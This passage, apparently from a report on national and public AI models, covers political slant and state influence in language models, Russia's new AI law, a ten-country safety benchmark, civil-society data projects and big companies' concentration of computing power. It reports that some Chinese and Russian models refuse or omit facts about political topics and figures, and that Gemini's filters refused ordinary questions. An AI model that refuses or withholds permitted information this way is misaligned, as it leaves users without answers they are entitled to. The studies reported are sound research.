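Some evidence supports governments' complaint that foreign models reflect foreign politics. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models, each in up to six languages, to describe 3,991 political figures. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was on a five-point scale. The researchers tagged the figures by what they stood for, such as environmentalism or a free market, and compared the average ratings.

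A single scale, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for more than half of the variation between models and languages. Teuken, a German model designed by its developers to reflect European values, was at the progressive end when it answered in French or Spanish. Jais, from the Emirati company G42, and the Saudi model Silma were at the conservative nationalist end. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which preferred Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok favoured those who stood for national sovereignty.

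Buyl and colleagues doubt that a neutral position exists, and they suggest that governments may want to support home-grown models for this reason. This is a fair argument, because if one company's chatbot answers most of a country's questions about its own past, that company's judgements, which nobody in the country chose, carry a lot of weight.

But the same objection can apply to a national model. The study compared models with one another, not with public opinion, so it cannot show that Jais reflects the views of Emiratis or Teuken those of Germans. It also did not identify what caused the differences, and the models' answers date from late 2024.

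### State media in the training text

A government that controls the press can influence a model without owning it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happens in six linked studies, most of them about China.

The researchers first examined CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. In its Chinese part, 3.1 million documents (1.64 percent) shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed through an official app. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching documents in the training data.

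To see whether such text changes a model, they continued the pretraining of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original did almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original Llama answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

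Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, asked once in Chinese and once in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. On questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50 percent, as expected by chance.

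The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. This correlation could have other causes. The Llama experiment is better evidence of cause, but that model had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so new text may have changed its answers unusually easily.

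Many national teams further train a foreign model on text in their own language, much as Waight and colleagues did with Llama. Where the government controls the press, the resulting model may well favour the government, even if no official asks for this and the developers only want better grammar. A national model could therefore be more biased towards the government than the foreign one it replaces.

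### Telling deliberate control from inherited bias

A model can absorb a slant from its training text without anyone censoring it. To find out whether developers have also restricted it on purpose, researchers look for patterns that the training text alone would be unlikely to produce.

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

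Asking in English made much less difference than where the model came from, so censored Chinese text is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before the 2023 rules took effect. One early model with academic origins is thin evidence, though, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

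Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse help with mobilising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research, which found that Chinese internet censorship targets collective action more than criticism.

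The difference between China and other places also appeared in open-weight models. A national model built on Chinese weights may therefore have some of Beijing's restrictions, and the government building it should test for them before release.

### GigaChat and Russia's new law

The clearest audit of a government-backed model outside China covers GigaChat, from the Russian state bank Sberbank. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) examined about 156,000 answers from 14 models about 2,371 political figures. GigaChat and YandexGPT, from the technology company Yandex, refused most often in Russian and most often about people born in Russia. Both sometimes gave the same stock reply to many different questions, which suggests an output filter rather than gaps in knowledge.

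A refusal alone is weak evidence of state censorship, because companies have their own reasons to avoid controversy. Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, most often refused questions about people from the United States and other developed countries, and no government is known to have ordered that. Counting refusals can also miss censorship. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures, but it often left out facts that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. Noels and colleagues call this soft censorship, but they may have overestimated it because most of the models they compared were Western and Wenxiaoyan's answers were short.

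The audit reused answers that Buyl and colleagues had collected, so it is not independent of their study. All the models date from 2024, but GigaChat does not seem to have become more open since. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) introduces an interview with Anna Ryzhova of the University of Passau, who explains why GigaChat and Yandex's current chatbot refuse even innocent questions about Vladimir Putin.

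Russia has since written this kind of control into an AI law, which the lower house passed in July 2026. The law creates two official categories, "sovereign" models and "national" models, and national models may contain foreign open-source components. To enter either category, a model needs confirmation that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", under a procedure the government will set. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 1 March 2027 as the starting date for these provisions. The government may also decide where people can use only sovereign or national models, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026).

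Russian officials have said openly that they want AI to reflect the state's values. In November, Alexander Zhuravsky, a member of the presidential administration, called for testing models against traditional values (Татар-информ, *В АП заявили о планах проверять ИИ на соответствие традиционным ценностям*, 2026). On 2 December another Kremlin official, Boris Rapoport, told political consultants that the state needs to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly, and estimated that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, expects at least two sovereign models to be registered in spring 2027. *Шадаев* (Церковный, 2026) reports that such models should get priority in education, health care and public administration. Pupils may then ask history questions of a model that has passed a government test of its values.

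### Safety in ten countries

A model can also do harm that nobody intended, and small teams can afford less of the testing and retraining that would prevent it.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 frontier models with 27 local ones in ten countries, including France, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. For each country, it includes 450 harmful requests that a model should refuse, based on local conditions such as fraud involving South Korea's large housing deposits. It also includes 100 harmless-looking requests, each containing a cultural mistake that the model should point out, such as sending chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death. Two native speakers per country checked the material.

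These are the averages for some of the frontier models:

| Model | Helped with harmful requests (%) | Noticed the cultural mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 18.1 | 60.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 11.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8 | 13.8 |

Most of the local models identified fewer than 15 percent of the cultural mistakes relating to their own countries. Several, including Germany's Teuken and France's Lucie, identified none. This is a poor result for projects that governments often justify on cultural grounds. The test gives credit only for raising a problem unprompted, so a low score doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information. Even the frontier models identified 83 percent of the problems in short, direct questions but only 50 percent in longer tasks.

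Some local models looked safe when tested with harmful requests. The French model CroissantLLM helped with only 8 percent, but it also scores near chance on a general knowledge test, so it may often have failed to understand what the user wanted. Choi and colleagues found that seven local models helped with fewer than 35 percent of the harmful requests, but four of these gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than proper refusals. Such a model could become more dangerous as its language skills improve, so its developers need to repeat the safety tests after every upgrade.

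The choice of base model also affects safety. Many national projects start from a Llama model, and the one in this test helped with nearly every harmful request, even without the damage that adaptation did to safeguards in the Thai and Nordic models. Qwen3.5 was much safer, though it may have political restrictions.

The percentages overstate the danger in everyday use because the researchers kept only requests that had already succeeded against other models and counted partial help as a failure. Another model, GPT-5.2, graded the responses, and its grades matched those of human graders on 83 percent of the harmful requests they checked. The large differences between models are more reliable than the exact figures.

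### Safeguards against misuse

Publishing the training data and the rules for answers lets outsiders see what a government or developer has chosen. Buyl and colleagues prefer this transparency to laws that demand neutrality, because a government can define "neutral" to suit itself. Publication has limits, since very few people can search trillions of tokens, and scripted articles often appear on ordinary websites.

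Independent audits can catch some of what readers miss. For an audit to be useful, auditors have to test in the national language, look for omissions as well as refusals, and repeat the tests for each new version. Open weights let auditors test the model without permission, but they should also test the public service, since an output filter may exist only there.

A governing body at arm's length from ministers would make it harder for an official to order changes to a national model's answers. Lu and colleagues describe several ways to organise a national model, including publicly funded institutes with a public-interest mandate and technical autonomy. Such an institute still depends on ministers for its budget, as public broadcasters do, so a long funding agreement may protect it better than a statement of independence.

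Having several models in public use limits the damage when one is biased. The table shows to what extent four national efforts have these safeguards.

| Model | Data and rules published | Outside testing | Who runs it | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Charter, and programs to rebuild the data | Tests of knowledge; anyone can do more | Two universities and a supercomputing centre | Court staff can choose other models |
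| SEA-LION, Singapore | Weights, but not all the data behind them | Main benchmark is AI Singapore's own | State-backed programme | Agencies also use commercial models |
| South Korea's three finalists | Weights | Choi and colleagues tested a model from each | Private companies with state support | Three rivals, plus foreign models |
| GigaChat, Russia | Neither data nor weights for the version audited | Noels and colleagues | State bank | Government may restrict them |

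Switzerland comes closest to having all four, though outside tests of Apertus have mostly measured knowledge, not political slant. South Korea's outside testing is useful but not fully independent. Staff from the country's AI safety institute and from KT, which sells a competing model, worked on XL-SafetyBench.

Letting people use other models is the easiest of these safeguards to provide, because the other models already exist, but a government can also remove it easily. A Swiss court clerk who doubts an answer from Apertus can try the same question in Llama, while a Russian official may soon have access only to approved models.

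## What civil society contributes to building models

Public money bought the supercomputer behind Apertus, two Swiss universities led the training, and a private company adapted the model for the canton of Ticino. Supporters of collaboration across sectors want civil society to join this division of labour. In their view, governments bring money, law and public data, universities train models, and companies run services. Civil society brings language data, knowledge of the people a model will affect, and outside scrutiny. It should also bring legitimacy, meaning that those people accept how others made the decisions.

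The other parties could supply much of this themselves. A ministry can hire native speakers, a university can audit a dataset, and an elected government usually has a better claim to speak for the public than a charity. Civil society is worth involving where it does these jobs better or does something nobody else would do.

### Speech and text from volunteers

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, has collected donated speech since 2017 through its Common Voice project. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, and others check that each recording matches its sentence. By March 2024, volunteers had recorded about 31,000 hours in 124 languages and checked about 20,000 of those hours. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, had more than 2,000 hours, far more than most European languages, because the local start-up Digital Umuganda had organised people to record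 it.

A government could buy such recordings, and some already pay for language data every year. Kayser-Bril puts Slovakia's spending on its national corpus at about €30,000 a year, Estonia's on language resources at close to €1 million and Lithuania's at almost €10 million. But these states are paying for their own national languages. Speakers of a minority language have to hope that a ministry takes an interest, and some would rather it did not, as the fears about a Romani model show.

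Volunteers are only useful if they know the language. Kayser-Bril mentions enthusiasts who for years filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with gibberish from poor translation tools. Text collected automatically can also be unusable. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited volunteers to read samples from 205 language-specific web collections, and at least 15 contained no usable text. Researchers at Google helped to lead the audit, but it still needed people who could read the samples.

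Masakhane is a network of African researchers that formed in 2019. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto et al., 2020) describes its early work. Participants picked a language they knew, trained a translation model with shared code and free online computing, and published the result. Many had no formal training in the field. They produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and people evaluated the output for about a third of them.

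Much of their text came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witness publications in hundreds of languages. The Jehovah's Witnesses later refused permission to use it, and its hosts took it offline. A ministry or university with copyright lawyers might have prevented this, which is a reason for dividing the work.

Masakhane's members then made smaller, better collections of their own. *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (Adelani and colleagues, 2022) covers news translation for 16 African languages. The most effective method was to fine-tune a large existing translation model on a few thousand careful translations. The speakers needed the existing models, which came from companies such as Meta and Google, but even a small group of speakers could supply the translations the companies lacked.

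Masakhane now has a grant-making offshoot, the Masakhane African Languages Hub. Its 2025 pilot drew 93 applications, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that a later call, LINGUA Africa, drew more than 800 applications from 64 countries, and that the Hub chose 26 in August 2026. The winners listed by Microsoft include a women lawyers' association in Malawi, which wants to improve access to justice in Chichewa, and an Ethiopian university that is collecting school material in Awngi. OpenAI would probably not have chosen either project unprompted.

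The money comes from the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) puts the grants at $50,000 to $250,000 per project, plus credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. The 26 grants can therefore total at most $6.5 million in cash, about an eighth of Singapore's budget for SEA-LION.

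### Who may stop a release

Te Hiku Media is a tribal radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, with recordings going back to 1990. In 2018 it held a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori phrases in ten days by reading them aloud. It used these recordings to build a system that turns Māori speech into text.

The station's staff describe what happened next in Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*. As they increased the training audio from about 400 hours to 5,000 and changed the model's design, the word error rate fell from 27 percent to 10 percent. This is the standard measure of such systems:

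word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct transcript

When a second person spoke in an interview, the system still often left out their words. The engineers trained it on recordings of different speakers joined together, and the error rate fell again. But two or three language specialists also read the transcripts and found that the new version had introduced a new problem.

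Native speakers in the region often pronounce "wh" as "h". They say "hakamua" for "whakamua" (forward), which the older versions had always spelled correctly. The new one sometimes wrote "haka mua", which makes no sense. The error rate can easily hide this. Suppose the old version misses 60 words in a 1,000-word interview with an elder. The new version misses only 10 but splits 15 dialect words in two, and each split counts as one wrong word and one extra. The error rate falls from 6 percent to 4 percent, even though those 15 words no longer make sense.

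The specialists refused to allow this version to be used. They were willing to accept another new fault, in which the model confused the small words "ko" and "kua", because either word was grammatical. The engineers suspected that adding 930 hours of English had caused the model to interpret "h" as the sound in "happy". They added about 90 hours of recordings with many regional accents and more than 500 hours of artificial recordings that switch between the two languages. These additions fixed the problem with the dialect and further reduced the overall error rate.

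A company or a university could have hired a linguist who noticed the same fault, but Te Hiku let its specialists overrule a better score because the station is accountable to the region's five tribes. This evidence comes from the station, but the account is more credible because it is unusually specific about a failure.

The state paid for much of this work. New Zealand's business ministry funds Papa Reo, Te Hiku's seven-year language project. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* says Papa Reo is the only project of its kind not led by a university. Te Hiku had attracted $15 million in funding by 2022, presumably in New Zealand dollars, according to slides by its technology chief (Mahelona, 2022, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*).

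Te Hiku licenses its data under a Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, rather than putting it in the public domain. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* explains that contributors keep ownership of what they recorded and that the licence bars uses such as discrimination and surveillance. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that the licence covers all of Te Hiku's outside partnerships. A similar idea appeared earlier in Canada, where Indigenous nations began asserting rights over data about them in 1998 and later set these out as ownership, control, access and possession (Yew and colleagues).

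The licence protects the archive but not the language as a whole. Te Hiku's staff complained in 2023 that OpenAI had trained its speech model, Whisper, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio without asking Māori. ChatGPT already writes the standard Māori of schools and television fluently, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026). Companies can apparently train models in standard Māori without the community's help, but they are less likely to have data on the regional dialects, or anyone with the authority to say how a machine should use an elder's voice.

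The University of Waikato has had to consider who should control its synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Instead of releasing the voice model publicly, project leader Te Taka Keegan is discussing with three tribes how they might become its guardians. The project's funding shows how much such projects depend on favours. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Google offered an unsolicited award with no restrictions, which Keegan first thought was a hoax. IEEE Spectrum reports that a Wellington company also donated a year of hosting and computing.

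### A thousand researchers and one model

These projects made data or small models. BigScience, which ran from May 2021 to 2022, built a large language model in the open. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, coordinated more than 1,000 researchers, most of them volunteers. France contributed roughly €3 million worth of computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. The model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, and was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

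Participants helped choose BLOOM's languages. The organisers began with some of the world's most widely spoken languages, then let any group of three or more fluent speakers add another if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. As a result, BLOOM covered many African languages that commercial developers ignored at the time, though it left out German, Russian and Japanese.

The BLOOM paper reports that the model translated very poorly between Swahili and Yoruba, which were both on its list of languages, because its training data contained so little text in either. In Stanford University's HELM comparison, which was mostly in English, BLOOM was also less accurate than OPT, a model of the same size that a much smaller team at Meta had released two months earlier.

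BLOOM dated quickly, and the rule for training compute shows part of the reason:

6 × 176 billion × 366 billion tokens = 3.9 × 10^23 operations

Apertus, a later model less than half the size of BLOOM, was trained with about 16 times as much compute. It was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter, compared with only about two for BLOOM. In February 2023, seven months after BLOOM's release, Meta published the first Llama models, which were far smaller and generally better. Researchers had already fine-tuned BLOOM to follow instructions in many languages, but most developers moved to Llama.

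Civil society contributors were valuable because they decided which data sources were acceptable in languages the engineers could not read, and documented the process so that others could copy it. The training itself did not need a thousand people, as Meta's small team had shown with a model of this size. The contributors also wrote a licence that forbids certain uses, including medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime, but it is difficult to enforce once someone has downloaded the weights.

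### GPT-NL and the publishers

The Dutch government took a more cautious approach to consent with GPT-NL, a national language model from the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which provides computing for Dutch universities. The team trains the model only on text that is in the public domain, openly licensed, from the public sector or covered by an agreement with its owner. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) puts the public budget at €13.5 million and the team at about 25 people.

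GPT-NL's biggest agreement is with NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of commercial news publishers. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), the agreement and the participation of the news agency ANP gave the project more than 20 billion tokens. KB, the Dutch national library, supplied old books and papers. In return, it gets a say in the project through the content board, where it has had a seat since 2024.

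Publishers can withdraw from GPT-NL, but their articles stay in the existing model because the team cannot retrain it on demand. They continue to receive compensation until the next version comes out, though the amount may be small. Publishers get nothing in advance and share half of the net licence revenue, so if GPT-NL earned €1 million a year after costs, contributors would receive €500,000 in total.

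GPT-NL may not earn even that. Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) compares it with the 8-billion-parameter Apertus on four Dutch tests, using scores from late 2025. Apertus scored higher on all four, although it is smaller and was not designed for Dutch. GPT-NL scored barely above chance on factual knowledge.

Open Future blames GPT-NL's strict data rules. A former project leader estimated that GPT-NL had less than 55 billion tokens of Dutch. A single public collection of web text contains more than 150 billion. The project even avoided Wikipedia, whose licence permits reuse, apparently for fear of having to release the model openly. Apertus used the open web and removed sites whose owners had objected.

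The two models differ in other ways, and GPT-NL's developers had not yet fine-tuned the version tested. Open Future, a European think tank, also has its own solution to promote, a levy on the revenue of all commercial models that would pay the people and institutions behind public information. Still, GPT-NL did badly enough in the comparison to worry anyone who hopes to pay journalists from its earnings. Computer Weekly reported more favourably that the model summarises better than GPT-3, but that is a weak comparison because GPT-3 came out in 2020.

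It is also unclear how far this counts as a deal with civil society, since NDP represents businesses. The Dutch authors' union has pointed out that nobody has settled whether or how the journalists who wrote the articles will be paid.

By spring 2026, five organisations were running pilots of GPT-NL, all of them from the project's own institutions or financed by the interior ministry. One pilot tests the model in a chatbot that nearly 30 municipalities use. The developers planned a wider release for the second half of the year. They have already published a cleaned collection of openly licensed text for others to use, which *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes.

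### Public AI as a programme

Each of these projects had to find its own money and computers. Supporters of public AI want permanent institutions to provide both. Public AI means AI that is publicly funded or accountable, open to all and run for public benefit. A 2025 white paper by Open Future and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, treats how public an AI system is as a matter of degree. For example, a model can be open but run for profit, or publicly owned but closed.

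The white paper recommends public spending on computing, data and models together, since a country that funds only one of them still depends on others for the rest. Its most ambitious proposal is to keep at least one fully open model close to the capabilities of the best commercial ones. It also proposes smaller specialised models alongside it, and shared data whose contributors help decide who may use it.

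Current AI is the largest attempt so far to fund this kind of work internationally. It launched at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025 as a $400 million investment, according to its press release (Current AI, 2025, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership*). The French government put in €100 million. Other funders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google and Salesforce. The partner countries include Chile, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria.

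By July 2026, commitments to Current AI had passed $400 million. They had apparently grown little in 17 months, and the target was $2.5 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that a first round of grants gave four organisations a total of $3.2 million. That is less than 1 percent of the money pledged, though Current AI also spends on its own projects.

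One of these is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that Current AI and its partners built in seven weeks from open-source parts, with Apertus as the model. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes some unusual features. Users can see how much energy they have used and delete all their data with one click, and the chatbot does not pretend to be a person or try to keep them talking. A company that earns money from attention has little reason to build a chatbot that doesn't try to prolong conversations. It is unclear whether this feature will lead people to choose Alpha Chat over ChatGPT.

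The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the maker of ChatGPT, gave $50 million to 163 American non-profits in October 2026 (OpenAI Foundation, 2026, *Supporting Communities*). That is more than 15 times Current AI's first round, and it followed another $50 million fund the year before. The recipients mostly provide community services, arts and local news, and few will build models. They can use any company's products or none, but a charity that hopes for another grant has a reason to avoid criticising OpenAI. Masakhane's Hub and Current AI both take money from Google, so they have a similar reason to avoid criticising Google.

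### Token consultation and unpaid work

Critics say that much of what developers call participation changes nothing. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. For example, a company might listen to people at a workshop, build what it had already planned and then advertise the workshop. Sloane and colleagues also point out that many people take part without knowing it, for example by picking out traffic lights to prove they are human, which can label images for an AI system. They recommend treating participation as work, with consent and pay, and building long-term relationships in which participants have real power.

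Defenders of participation mostly accept this and try to set a stricter standard. Humanity AI, a fund backed by ten American philanthropies, is offering $10 million for projects in which communities are "setting the agenda, not just informing it" (Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*). That standard is still vague, and it is more practical to ask what participants can stop or change. Te Hiku's specialists could block a release and BigScience's volunteers could add a language, but the Icelandic volunteers who rated GPT-4's answers could do neither.

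The complaint about unpaid work is harder to answer, because openness makes the problem worse. Anyone can use Common Voice, including companies that sell speech recognition. Nvidia gave the project $1.5 million in 2021, but most commercial users owe it nothing. Microsoft expects every LINGUA Africa project to contribute openly licensed resources, which Microsoft, as a seller of AI products, can use too. Vendors already market "sovereign" AI to communities.

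| Project | Who decided on the data | Who can use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Volunteers, within Mozilla's rules | Anyone |
| Te Hiku Media | The station and its language specialists | Partners that accept its licence |
| BLOOM | Organisers and groups of speakers | Anyone, except for the banned uses |
| LINGUA Africa | Projects that the Hub selected | Anyone, under open licences |
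| GPT-NL | Developers and the text's owners | Customers who request the model |

Closing the data also makes it harder for others to use. A student in Nairobi can build on Common Voice immediately, but would have to negotiate with Te Hiku to use its data. Open access probably matters more for a large language with many users, while control may matter more for a small community whose recordings include family histories. Payment is a partial remedy in both cases, and LINGUA Africa's grants at least fund data collection, whereas most Common Voice volunteers received no such money.

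Volunteers also seldom represent the public as a whole. Among Common Voice contributors who gave their sex, men have recorded much more of the English than women. BigScience had Yoruba speakers but apparently no group ready to take on German. Te Hiku speaks for five northern tribes, which is one reason Keegan's team approached three other tribes about its own voice. Masakhane's members are researchers, and a researcher in Lagos may know little about what a farmer wants from a chatbot.

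None of this makes companies or ministries more representative. A New Zealand government can claim a mandate from the whole country, but earlier governments tried for generations to replace the Māori language with English, so many Māori would not accept a ministry as guardian of their recordings. It would help if every group said whom it represents and whom it has not reached.

Consultation also takes time, and models become outdated within months. GPT-NL began in 2023 and was still in closed testing in June 2026. BLOOM took a year to prepare and came out only seven months before Llama. It isn't clear that participation caused most of these delays, since GPT-NL was also small and short of money. Starting with a finished model may avoid the problem. Alpha Chat's developers did this and spent their seven weeks on how the chatbot should behave. Data also stays useful for longer than models.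 Te Hiku built its first system on Mozilla's DeepSpeech software. Mozilla wound DeepSpeech down in 2021, but Te Hiku carried on by moving its recordings to a newer design from Nvidia.

### Taking part in a general model

Te Hiku's specialists could judge their system because it does one job for people they know. A general model may have millions of users, and its developers cannot predict most of what they will ask. Almost everyone has a stake in such a model, but few can say in advance what it is. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that participation in building general models tends to be shallow for this reason.

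One proposal is to put more of the effort into particular applications, such as a tool that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first. It also calls for a middle layer between these applications and the general model, called the subfloor, with shared data, tests and rules for a whole field such as medicine or journalism. Nurses can identify which mistakes in a medical summary are dangerous, and every hospital can then reuse the tests based on their judgment. A collection like Te Hiku's Māori recordings could serve as the subfloor for a language.

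At least one AI developer has made a serious attempt to involve the public in shaping a general model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules that won broad support. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and was just as good at language and mathematics. Ordinary people can evidently write usable rules for a general model, but Anthropic decided what to do with them. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it mentioned adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

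BigScience let participants make a narrower decision, which languages to include, and their choices shaped the finished model. This suggests that outsiders can influence general models when the question is specific and they know more about it than the developers. Many choices in building a national model are like this, such as which archives to use, which dialects to test and which mistakes should delay a release. Switzerland, for example, could let Romansh speakers decide whether the next Apertus is good enough to offer in Romansh.

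## Large companies' advantages, and how far public bodies can match them

Choosing which dialects to test is a small decision compared with those OpenAI or Google makes when planning a new model. Sceptics conclude that whoever has the computing power, talent, data and users decides how AI develops, and that everyone else can only react.

People with very different politics believe this. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, say the industry has outsized control over both the rules for AI and the public debate about it, and look to labour movements and marginalised communities for resistance. On the right, Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column for the Washington Examiner, argues that the big companies don't need to capture the rules because they created them. Some admirers of the companies share this premise and welcome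 the result. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 interview study, heard of executives who dismiss outside experts as out of date and say that only "the builders" understand AI well enough to judge its risks.

### Models, computing power and money

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities made one on their own and five with companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42.

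The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff select models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are highly cited. It is therefore a good guide to who works at the frontier, but it doesn't reliably show who can make a usable model. Four of South Korea's five models on the list came from LG AI Research, one of the companies in the government's contest.

Computing power is just as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google has about a quarter of the total, or the equivalent of roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Alps, the public supercomputer used to train Switzerland's Apertus, has nearly 11,000 chips of similar power, so Google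 has about 450 times as much computing power.

Private ownership on this scale is recent. HumanProgress quotes Epoch AI's finding that companies owned about 40 percent of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025. The underlying study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put 75 percent of the total in the United States and 15 percent in China, which explains CNAS's figure of 90 percent for the two countries together. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records, that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese companies own only about 5 percent, but that excludes smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI's two methods give similar shares for the United States, but China's share is uncertain.

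AI developers do not always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Governments can rent computing power too, though often from the same few owners.

Public money for AI is far scarcer than private money. Stanford HAI reports that American public bodies spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same 12 years. These totals are not strictly comparable, because investors' money also pays for marketing and for companies that never train a model. But private investment in that one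 year was 14 times American public spending over 12 years, so the gap would remain large even if the comparison were off by a wide margin.

The five biggest cloud companies expect to spend a combined $645 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?*. The website is anonymous, but its total is consistent with the $125 billion that Shamir gave for Meta. South Korea's planned frontier project, one of the most expensive public attempts to build a model, has a budget of $3.5 billion, about 0.5 percent of the five companies' total.

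Large companies can also pay far more. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. The same sum would pay the team of 50 specialists in the earlier example, at $6 million a year, for about 40 years. Mila, a Canadian research institute, warns that regulators struggle to recruit AI specialists for this reason. Still, not all the talent goes to America. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head, and Stanford HAI finds that the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

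Users give the companies revenue, and often data for the next model. Governments have court records and national archives that no company can collect from the web, but they usually don't have a chatbot that people use every day. Companies have also become more secretive. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, so outsiders cannot repeat the work or check it properly.

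### From money to political influence

What sceptics fear is usually called regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from an industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes even heavy lobbying if it fails, as well as bad laws that officials came up with on their own.

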